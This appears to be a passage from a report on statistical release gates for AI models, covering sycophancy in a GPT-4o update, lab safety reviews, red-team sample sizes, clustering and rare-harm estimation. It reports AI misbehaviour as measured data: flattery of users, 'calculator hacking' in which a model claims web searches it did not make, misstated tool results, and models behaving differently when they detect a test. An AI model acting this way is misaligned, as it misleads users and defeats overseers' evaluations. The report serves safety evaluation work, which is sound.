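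An expected-loss rule would have required the company to decide in advance how much the testers' unease should count. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of updates have a serious fault of this kind. Because flattery pleases users, 80% of faulty updates do well in the A/B test, compared with 50% of sound ones. Testers report unease about 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones, regardless of the A/B result. The last column shows how many times worse releasing a faulty update must be than delaying a sound one for the rule to hold the update back.

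| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Hold back if a faulty release is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 19 |
| Good A/B test | 8% | 12 |
| Good A/B test, testers content | 4% | 25 |
| Good A/B test, testers uneasy | 25% | 3 |

Under these assumptions, the good A/B result raises the probability that the update is faulty. A company that considered a faulty release ten times as bad as a needless delay would still release the update based on the A/B result alone, but would hold it back once the testers expressed unease.

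The testers' reliability is hard to estimate because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if its testers had approved five sound updates in a row, the 95% upper limit on their false-alarm rate would still be 45%.

The table also depends on someone having thought of the fault. If sycophancy isn't in the model, the rule assigns no loss to it, and changing the weights on the other errors won't help. Adding it to the loss function helps little if the pilot collects no evidence about it, because the posterior probability of the fault stays at 5% and the endpoint shifts the verdict in the same direction for every update. A published false-go rate could therefore be correct for every endpoint it covered and still leave out sycophancy.

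A smaller stage limits the harm from faults that nobody has listed. If OpenAI had kept the update to 5% of users over that weekend, it would have reached at most about 25 million of the 500 million weekly users. But a small stage works only if someone looks beyond the average ratings, since the A/B test was already a small stage and its results had looked good.

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. Because this veto can only stop a release, it cannot raise the false-go rate on the measured endpoints. How often it would stop a sound update is unknown, because OpenAI did not say how serious a tester's concern must be to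 block a release.

### Reviews at AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient.

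Before staff can use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay recorded sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves. Letting a model through this gate carries a serious risk, because the model can then access the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

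Before a public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and outside organisations test the most capable models. OpenAI also re-examines the alerts that its monitors raised during staff use, so staff use serves as a pilot whose results inform the next decision. But a sample of employees does not include the future users who will deliberately try to make the model cause harm.

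The reviews, as 日本時事新聞 describes them, have no stated pass mark, number of test cases or chance of a wrong decision. OpenAI's rule for dangerous capabilities has no stated figures for these either. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

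The next level up is "Critical", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports the first model to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This description is fairly precise, but careful reviewers could disagree about how many systems count as "many".

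Anthropic and Google DeepMind had similar rules when METR compared twelve companies' safety policies in December 2025. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's corresponding threshold was help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The wording resembles that of an expected-loss rule, but neither threshold includes a number, a sample size or an error rate.

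Microsoft argues in its own policy that thresholds of this kind give reviewers the flexibility to deal with different models and contexts while the understanding of these risks is still developing. METR says that xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks, although xAI says it "may utilize" its numbers. The EU's code of practice requires companies to define measurable risk levels, but a company can meet that requirement without saying how accurately it can measure them.

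Numerical capability thresholds can also fail in a way that clinical thresholds do not. A high score means that the model needs stronger safeguards, so if the testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, its score is too low and the error is a false go. Only seven of the twelve policies included a commitment to test for a model's full capabilities.

OpenAI also has two limited-access programmes for vetted experts, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. 日本時事新聞 gives no numerical condition for widening access to either. Vetting reduces the danger while access is limited, but it makes the early data less informative about the next stage. If 1,000 vetted security specialists never misuse a model, a company learns very little about how often the general public would misuse it.

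### Accuracy floors in Britain and phased release in Australia

The British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) has published the guidance closest to the red, amber and green thresholds used in clinical pilots. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) describes four phases for public services that use AI. A pilot tests whether the idea is worth pursuing, a managed beta tests whether the service is safe with limited users under controlled conditions, a beta extends the service to real users with real data, and in the live phase it runs at full scale. The guidance warns departments not to treat a successful pilot as proof that a service is ready to go live.

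The pass marks depend on how much harm a service could do:

| Risk tier | Minimum accuracy | Largest accuracy gap between protected groups | Most unsupported claims allowed | Minimum correct refusals of unsafe or out-of-scope requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 15 points | 10% | 80% |
| Medium | 85% | 10 points | 5% | 90% |
| High | 92% | 5 points | 2% | 95% |
| Critical | 95% | 3 points | 1% | 98% |

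A service below the lower threshold must pause, one in the amber band must fix the problem, and one above the green threshold may operate. The table has only one number for each metric, so it does not show how wide the amber band is. For new versions of a high-risk model, the guidance sets release steps of 5%, 25% and then 100%. It does not specify how many test questions to use or the probability of a wrong decision.

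Without a sample size, the same pass mark can be either lenient or severe. For critical services, CDDO wants a confidence interval reported alongside the accuracy figure, but does not say whether the whole interval must lie above 95%. With 100 independent test questions, the two readings give very different gates:

| Requirement | Service with 92% true accuracy passes | Service with 97% true accuracy passes |
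|---|---|---|
| At least 95 correct | 18% | 92% |
| At least 99 correct, so that the 95% lower limit is above 95% | 0.2% | 19% |

The limit on gaps between groups is even harder to apply. Suppose a critical service is 95% accurate for each of six groups, and the department tests it on 100 questions per group. By a normal approximation, the gap between the best and worst observed scores will exceed 3 points more than 80% of the time. A department that followed the rule literally would usually judge the service unfair, and could easily waste months trying to correct a difference that arose by chance.

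Australia's government standard leaves more to each agency. Criterion 117 in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 35* requires a phased rollout, for example by sending part of the traffic to the new version or giving it to some users first. Under Criterion 118, agencies must check that the whole system, including its data, is ready, and should understand what happens if a supplier updates the model automatically. The statement sets no threshold, sample size or error rate.

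### Safety cases and the argument for judgement

Some developers consider a safety case, as used for driverless cars, a better basis for a release decision than a set of thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

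A safety case might have helped with GPT-4o because its writers have to explain why the evidence supports their claim. If OpenAI had written that the update was good for users because they rated it highly, a reviewer could have asked whether people always rate highly what is good for them. Checking ratings against a threshold doesn't prompt reviewers to ask this. But a safety case can omit faults its writers never considered, and unless it includes a calculation like those for driverless cars, readers can't tell from it how often such arguments turn out to be wrong.

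Supporters of judgement can point to GPT-4o itself, where the testers' vague impressions were better evidence than the precise measurements, and to cases in which reviewers held back a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the nonprofit's oversight of OpenAI, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more information before a final review. This is evidence that the committee uses its power, but estimating its error rate would also require knowing how many models it reviewed and which were unfit.

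Judgement also depends on people being willing to object. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to raise concerns "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI had dismissed all three from its safety and alignment staff shortly before they wrote it, and they warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. In the earlier illustration, testers report unease about 60% of faulty updates. If fear suppressed half of those reports, the share of faulty updates that went unreported would rise from 40% to 70%, and the test results would not show the change.

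Outside reviewers have less reason to keep quiet. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

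One reason to state error rates in advance is that they expose bad rules before anyone relies on them. A department that calculated how often a fair service would fail the 3-point limit would collect more data or change the limit. Clear numbers can also prevent needless stops. CDDO reports that government departments most often fail by never deploying an AI service, because no one knows what counts as good enough.

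A company can also measure the error rate of its reviewers' judgement. It could train versions of a model with deliberate faults, such as flattery or excessive caution, mix them with sound versions and ask its reviewers to assess them without knowing which is which. If the reviewers caught all of 29 independently produced faulty versions, the company could state with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of such faults. The share of sound versions they wrongly flagged would give an estimate of the false alarm rate.

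The exercise would cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and these might be more obvious than real ones. But because the reviewers would not know what to look for, it would test whether they notice problems that are not on their list. For GPT-4o, it could have given OpenAI a rough idea of how much weight to put on a tester's feeling that something was slightly off.

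## Rare harms in language models: what a clean result supports

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough for users to notice it within a weekend. A harm that occurs once in a million replies is harder to detect, because a pilot will probably end without a single case. The result will then be the same whether the model never causes the harm or will cause it thousands of times after a full release. If the harm is also severe, release under an expected-loss rule requires especially strong evidence, which a pilot of ordinary size can't provide.

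### The sample size for a clean result

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result carries. In a red-team evaluation, people or programs try to get harmful output from a model. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harm in a share *p* of trials, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n* for the unsafe model and (1 − *p*/2)^*n* for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

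Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

If Λ is close to 1, both models would produce a clean result about equally often, so it does little to tell them apart.

Let *O* be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The odds after a clean result are *O* × Λ. If a wrong release costs *L* times as much as a needless delay, releasing has the lower expected loss when these odds are below 1/*L*. Setting *O* × Λ equal to 1/*L* and solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials the company needs:

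*n* ≥ ln(*L* × *O*) / [ln(1 − *p*/2) − ln(1 − *p*)]

For small *p*, the denominator is close to *p*/2, so a harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 at even odds increases the number of trials by only 50%.

Kaur's main example has an *L* of 100 and even prior odds, so the numerator is ln(100), or 4.605. If *p* is 1 in 100, the denominator is 0.005038. Dividing gives 914.1, so the company needs 915 clean trials.

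| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials needed | Trials needed for an acceptable model to pass nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | About 6,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | About 62,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | About 620,000 |

Kaur does not calculate the last column, but it matters for a gate. In the first row, an acceptable model causes harm on average once in 200 trials, so it has only a 1% chance of passing a gate that requires 915 trials without harm. To avoid stopping nearly all acceptable models, the company has to run more trials and tolerate some harms. With 6,200 trials, the same expected-loss rule allows a release after up to 38 harms. An acceptable model would cause about 31 and an unsafe one about 62.

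The test becomes much easier if the acceptable model is far safer than the unsafe one. If the acceptable model's harm rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 200, the company needs only 463 clean trials, and that model passes 95% of the time.

Public test sets are large enough to detect only common harms. Kaur reviews eight, the largest of which has 2,100 questions. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, and a model that causes harm once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance of passing all of them. A clean result on AdvBench does show, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 1 in 174. This bound assumes independent prompts, but prompts written from the same template tend to fail together, like the correlated tests in Pollanen's model.

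### Tests that separate models sharply

The same calculation works for expert attackers. Kaur replaces *p* and *p*/2 with the chances that a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. The evidence in a failed attack depends on both:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns needed to shift the odds 100-fold | Chance that an acceptable model withstands them all |
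|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3 | 73% |
| 90% | 85% | 12 | Less than one in a billion |
| 90% | 90% | No number is enough | – |

In the first row, an unsafe model withstands a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time. Each failed campaign therefore multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9, and three multiply them by 729. A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. In the last row, attackers break unsafe models just as often as in the first, but they break acceptable ones at the same rate, so a failed campaign doesn't change the odds.

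A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the expert adapts each prompt to the last answer and the prompts are therefore not independent. To estimate the 90% success rate against an unsafe model, the company also needs a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The estimate may not apply to the new model, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If the true success rate against an unsafe model were 50% instead of 90%, three failed campaigns would shift the odds by a factor of about 6 instead of 729.

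Campaigns show whether a determined attacker can obtain harmful output, but a company also needs to know how often the model goes wrong when nobody is attacking it, which requires a sample of ordinary conversations. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such prompts does not put an upper bound on the harm rate in ordinary use.

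### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model measured the rates of 20 known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeated the measurements on real traffic and compared the results with their forecasts.

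The new model was less likely to recognise these conversations as tests. A detector model used to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered three hypotheses in advance. The first two were that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a stated rate.

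The data did not support the first hypothesis. The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They outperformed the difficult-prompt tests in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The audit of real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third hypothesis predicted.

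Some forecasts were close and others far off. The rates below are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

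In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 21 times that. Chance can't explain a gap this large. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 available conversations with the previous model, it corresponds to about three cases, and the 95% upper limit would be about 4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A gate that allowed up to 10 cases per 100,000 would have passed this model with apparent confidence, and simulating more conversations would only have increased that confidence.

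Over three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult-prompt tests. Such predictions could help a company decide which endpoints to examine more closely before a release.

The final forecasts could not have guided the release of GPT-5.4 because they came after it. The researchers registered them on 20 April 2026, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. Their first set, registered on 6 March before the release, did not significantly beat either baseline (*p*-values of 0.64 and 0.13).

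### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

The third hypothesis needed a detection limit, because no sample can show that a new kind of misbehaviour never occurs. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. To keep the total chance of missing any of them to 5%, they allowed each type a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

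The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so a type that occurs in 1 in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average. The Poisson formula for rare events gives a probability of 0.005 that such a type appears nine times or fewer. The audit could therefore rule out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000, but not rarer ones.

These conversations came from real use in the weeks after the release. A simulation based on the 200,000 earlier conversations would have a limit of only 1 in 10,000 by the same calculation. Both limits also depend on how many cases the audit recognises. If it recognised only half, the limit for the larger sample would be 1 in 17,500. The evidence that the audit works is one retrospective success, in which it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where the behaviour first appeared.

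Rare types of harm can add up. Ten types, each just below the limit, would together affect about one reply in 3,500. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts an upper bound on the total probability that the next session contains any kind of failure not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it is low enough. The paper identifies 538 kinds of failure in about 5,000 sessions with coding agents. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind was below 10%.

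### The size of a full release

By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. If one model answered all of them, a failure that affected 1 in 35,000 replies would occur about 71,000 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once a day on average, the company would need about 7.5 billion clean replies, or three days of full traffic.

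A clean pilot gives little assurance about a much larger stage. Under a flat prior, after *n* clean replies, the chance that the next *N* will all be clean is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1). After 700,000 clean replies, that chance is 91% for the next 70,000, 50% for the next 700,000 and about 0.03% for a full day of ChatGPT traffic. This favours small increases between stages, as in the driverless-car schedules.

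For harms that take several steps, the number of attempts matters too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a test in which AI agents failed all ten attempts at each of four steps in a task. It calculates how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failures support a limit of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit falls to 10, because it no longer needs four successes in a row.

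Statistical methods can estimate the rates of some rare harms with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell and colleagues report that some requests produce a harmful reply only after 10,000 or more samples. To estimate such risks, they combine techniques that steer a model's behaviour with methods for estimating rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, extrapolates from test queries to the larger number expected in deployment. Such methods can estimate rates too low to measure by direct counting, but the estimates depend on the test queries resembling future ones.

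### When the prior decides the verdict

A prior can add evidence that a sample of conversations lacks, such as the record of a similar product. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new medical contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The data alone give a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. With a prior based on the old agent's known rate of 0.15%, the limit falls to 0.11%. A company could base a prior on its previous model, but the prior would have to allow for large changes, since calculator hacking more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

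A supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem. After *n* clean trials, a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior gives an average harm rate of *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*). When *n* is large, doubling *a* doubles the expected harm. Statisticians use both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) as neutral priors. After 700,000 clean replies, Beta(1, 1) gives an expected total of about 3,600 harms a day at ChatGPT's scale, and Beta(0.5, 0.5) gives about 1,800.

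For the rarest harms, the prior determines the verdict almost entirely. Suppose that a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a delay, that an acceptable model never causes the harm, and that the company has seen 700,000 clean replies:

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it produces 700,000 clean replies | Release if the prior probability of an unsafe model is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 92% |
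| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 10 million | 93% | 1.06% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.3% | 1.00% |
| Any rate, with no test at all | – | 0.99% |

For a harm rate of 1 in 10 million, the test changes the decision only if the company's prior probability was between 0.99% and 1.06%.

The company therefore needs other evidence, such as expert campaigns when the harm depends on an ability that experts can test. Three failed campaigns of the most informative kind in Kaur's example would reduce a 50% probability of an unsafe model to 0.14%, low enough for release. If the attackers' true success rate against an unsafe model were 50% instead of 90%, the probability would be about 15%, and the company should hold the model back.

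Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should state their real beliefs instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, because pessimism about one quantity can produce optimism about another. That is sound advice for an analyst with no stake in the result, but a company that wants to launch has a reason to consider the conservative priors developed for driverless cars. Those priors still require a defensible starting belief, as they did in reducing the 275-million-mile requirement.

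The loss also needs a limit because, as Li, Hays and colleagues point out, sampling cannot bound the expected loss from unseen failures if an undetectably rare event can cause unlimited harm. If the loss from a wrong release is a million times the loss from a delay, the cut-off for release without a test falls from 0.99% to about one in a million. A company could publish this cut-off with its clean result so outsiders can judge whether its other evidence justifies a prior probability that low.

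## How sample size and nuisance parameters differ between clinical and AI pilots

The error rate that matters at a gate is the one the system will have in the next stage, which a pilot measures only indirectly:

next-stage rate = pilot rate + gap

Clustering makes the pilot rate uncertain. This is a true nuisance-parameter problem, because a team can put a prior on the intracluster correlation and reduce the uncertainty by collecting more data of the right kind. A gap between the pilot rate and the next stage's rate appears when the users, the system or its behaviour change between stages. A pilot contains no data on this gap, so a larger pilot only makes the estimate of the pilot rate more precise. In the table, "break" means such a gap.

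| Condition | Clinical pilot | AI pilot | Nuisance parameter or break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Tens of people, often a few from each site | Many conversations from a few organisations | Nuisance parameter |
| Selection | Volunteers, as in the main trial | Chosen customers first, then the public, including attackers | Break, unless the pilot included some users of every kind |
| Stability | A drug stays the same | Models, prompts and tools change | Nuisance parameter if the update resembles past ones, otherwise a break |
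| Observation | Researchers observe the main trial too | A model may behave differently in a test | Break |
| Sequence of gates | Usually one pilot before the main trial | Several gates, often with similar tests | Nuisance parameter for overlapping errors, break for a fault no gate can detect |

### A hundred thousand conversations worth four hundred

Suppose each conversation's result has variance *σ*², and any two results from the same organisation have correlation *ρ*. The sum of *m* results from one organisation then has *m* variance terms of *σ*² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms of *ρσ*². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the organisation's average:

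(*σ*² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If the conversations were independent, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. The term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, as with the care homes. With *k* organisations, the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/*ρ*.

For 20 organisations, it works out as follows:

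| Conversations per organisation | Total | Effective size at *ρ* = 0.01 | At *ρ* = 0.05 | At *ρ* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 183 | 138 | 71 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,005 | 336 | 96 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1,961 | 398 | 100 |
| Unlimited | – | 2,000 | 400 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.05, increasing the conversations per organisation from 100 to 5,000 adds the equivalent of only 62 independent conversations. Adding organisations helps much more. If the company spread 2,000 conversations over 200 organisations instead of 20, the effective sample size would rise from 336 to about 1,380.

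If a gate ignores clustering, its stated error rate can be far too low. Suppose a gate passes any system with an observed failure rate of 2.5% or less, and a system's true rate is 3%. With 100,000 independent conversations, the system would almost never pass. If those conversations came from 20 organisations, with a correlation of 0.05 between outcomes within each organisation, it would pass about 30% of the time.

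The value of the correlation also matters more in AI pilots than in most clinical ones. Doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth with eight residents per care home, but by about half with 5,000 conversations per organisation. So an AI team can't assume that better information about the correlation would help as little as it did in REACH.

The limit of *k*/*ρ* applies to claims about organisations in general. Suppose a company has 25 clients, has piloted the system with 20 of them and makes a claim only about those 25. Differences between organisations then add uncertainty only through the five it left out, and the effective sample size is about 2,000 instead of 400.

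For rare harms, the effective sample size is only a rough guide. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each group its own rate. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 conversations on average. Treating the pilot as 400 independent conversations, its effective sample size, gives a 67% chance of finding no cases. Under the beta-binomial with the same correlation, each organisation has about a one in ten chance of reporting at least one case, and the chance that none of the 20 does is 12%. The second figure is lower because the harm is concentrated in a few organisations, where 5,000 conversations each are usually enough to reveal it.

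### How much clustering do AI tests show?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that allow for clustering with ones that do not. On three public tests with related questions, the clustered errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large. The largest ratio, from a reading test with many questions about each passage, implies a design effect of about 9, so the test provides about a ninth of the information that its number of questions suggests.

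Other papers have measured the correlation itself. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on questions generated from industrial maintenance rules. *Who Gets Named* (2026) analyses 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studies maths problems built from templates and programming tasks from 12 software repositories. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the difference between two models' scores across 14 academic subjects.

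| Source | Grouped by | Correlation | Items per group | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Maintenance rule | 0.90 | 45 | 40 |
| Qiu, maths | Template | 0.74 | 10 | 7.7 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 0.26 | 20 | 5.9 |
| Qiu, programming | Repository | 0.04 | 20 | 1.7 |
| *Resolution Diagnostics* | Subject | 0.001 | 859 | 1.9 |

Variants of one template are nearly the same question, while tasks from one repository have much less in common. But even a tiny correlation matters when the groups are large. The last row gives the median over nine pairs of models, and one of those pairs had a correlation of 0.036 and a design effect of 31.5. None of these studies grouped conversations by client organisation, so 0.05 is an assumption that a company would have to check against its own logs.

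Repeated grading has a similar limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of the same item by one judge model are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Estimating the correlation from a few groups

A pilot with 20 organisations gives only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the estimate is 0.05 and the organisations' true rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.10, so the effective sample size could be anywhere from about 200 to 680. Qiu cites a simulation study showing that pilots of cluster-randomised clinical trials are also usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

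Standard error bars are also unreliable in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with up to 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, even Miller's clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own pass rate was accurate at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same priors it used, but it generally still did at least as well as the standard intervals on data simulated from other priors.

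The UK AI Security Institute has published software for multilevel models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends these models for tests with fewer than 20 results per group. They estimate how much the groups differ and use the results from all groups to make each group's estimate more stable. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The multilevel model estimates overall performance at about 65%, midway between the two domains. People running an AI pilot need to make the same choice between pooling and a multilevel model if one client supplies most of the conversations.

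The example also shows that a prior on a nuisance parameter can be too narrow. Luettgau and colleagues' prior on variation between domains implies that two domains should differ by only a few percentage points, but these two differed by 37. The prior hardly affected the estimates for the domains because each had thousands of answers. In a small pilot, such a prior would make the organisations look too similar and the overall result too certain.

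Earlier tests can provide a better prior. Qiu used results from ten AI systems on the programming tasks to predict how much the scores of 119 others would vary when the tasks came from only a few repositories. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median. On the maths problems, intervals that ignored clustering contained the true score only about half the time when all 100 problems came from ten templates. Widening them with a correlation estimated on other questions raised this to 93%. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the widened intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. That measure is closer to what a company needs for harms where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

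### Users who were not in the pilot

Customers in an AI pilot volunteer or are invited, and they tend to be keen on the product. Clinical pilots also rely on volunteers, but the main trial usually recruits the same kind of people. A general AI release, by contrast, brings in users the company would not have invited.

If the pilot included every kind of user but in the wrong proportions, the company can correct the result by weighting. Qiu found that drawing programming tasks evenly from 12 repositories lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points, because the repositories differ in size and difficulty. Weighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the bias. But when all 40 tasks had to come from one repository, only three were large enough. The other nine could not be selected, so no weighting could make the estimate unbiased.

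Hostile users pose the same problem as those nine repositories. Suppose ordinary users receive harmful output in 1 in 100,000 conversations. After release, 1% of conversations come from attackers trying to obtain it, who succeed 2% of the time. The overall rate is then about 1 in 4,800, or 21 times the pilot rate, and attackers account for 95% of the harm. A pilot with a million trusted users would estimate the rate for ordinary users very well but would provide no information about the attackers' share of conversations or their success rate.

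A pilot with ordinary users doesn't show how much harm hostile users will cause at the next stage. A company can still put priors on the share of hostile users and their success rate, but it has to base them on other evidence, such as abuse reports from earlier products and attacks by hired experts. If the experts succeed half as often as real attackers, the company will estimate only about half the harm, however many ordinary users joined the pilot.

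### When the system changes between stages

A drug has the same formula in the pilot and the main trial, but an AI company may change the model, its instructions or its tools at any time, and a supplier may change them without notice. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore defines what is tested as a fixed configuration of the agent, including its model, the software around it and its environment.

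Results from an earlier configuration may still be useful. Suppose the old version failed in 2% of conversations, and past updates have moved the failure rate up or down with a standard deviation of *τ*. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, its uncertainty about the new rate would still have a standard deviation of *τ*. Old conversations can therefore never be worth more than this many conversations with the new version:

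*p*(1 − *p*) / *τ*²

Here *p* is the failure rate. If *τ* is 1 percentage point, the limit is 196. An old pilot with an effective sample size of 400 would then count as a sample of about 130.

As long as the next update is like the earlier ones, *τ* is a nuisance parameter that the company can estimate from past releases, but only roughly. If the changes in failure rate over five updates had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the 95% interval for *τ* would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The limit could then be anywhere from 30 to 500 conversations.

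An update can also change the intracluster correlation. On the programming tasks, the middle 90% of the systems Qiu studied had correlations between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 organisations and 5,000 conversations from each, the effective sample size would be about 2,800 at the lower correlation and 270 at the higher one.

If the update adds something earlier versions lacked, such as access to customers' email, the company can infer little about its effect from past changes and needs a new pilot.

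### Behaviour under observation

People may behave differently when they know that researchers are watching. In medicine this affects both the pilot and the main trial, so it matters less for the decision to move from one to the other. An AI model, however, may detect that it is in a safety test, classify later conversations as real, and behave differently in them.
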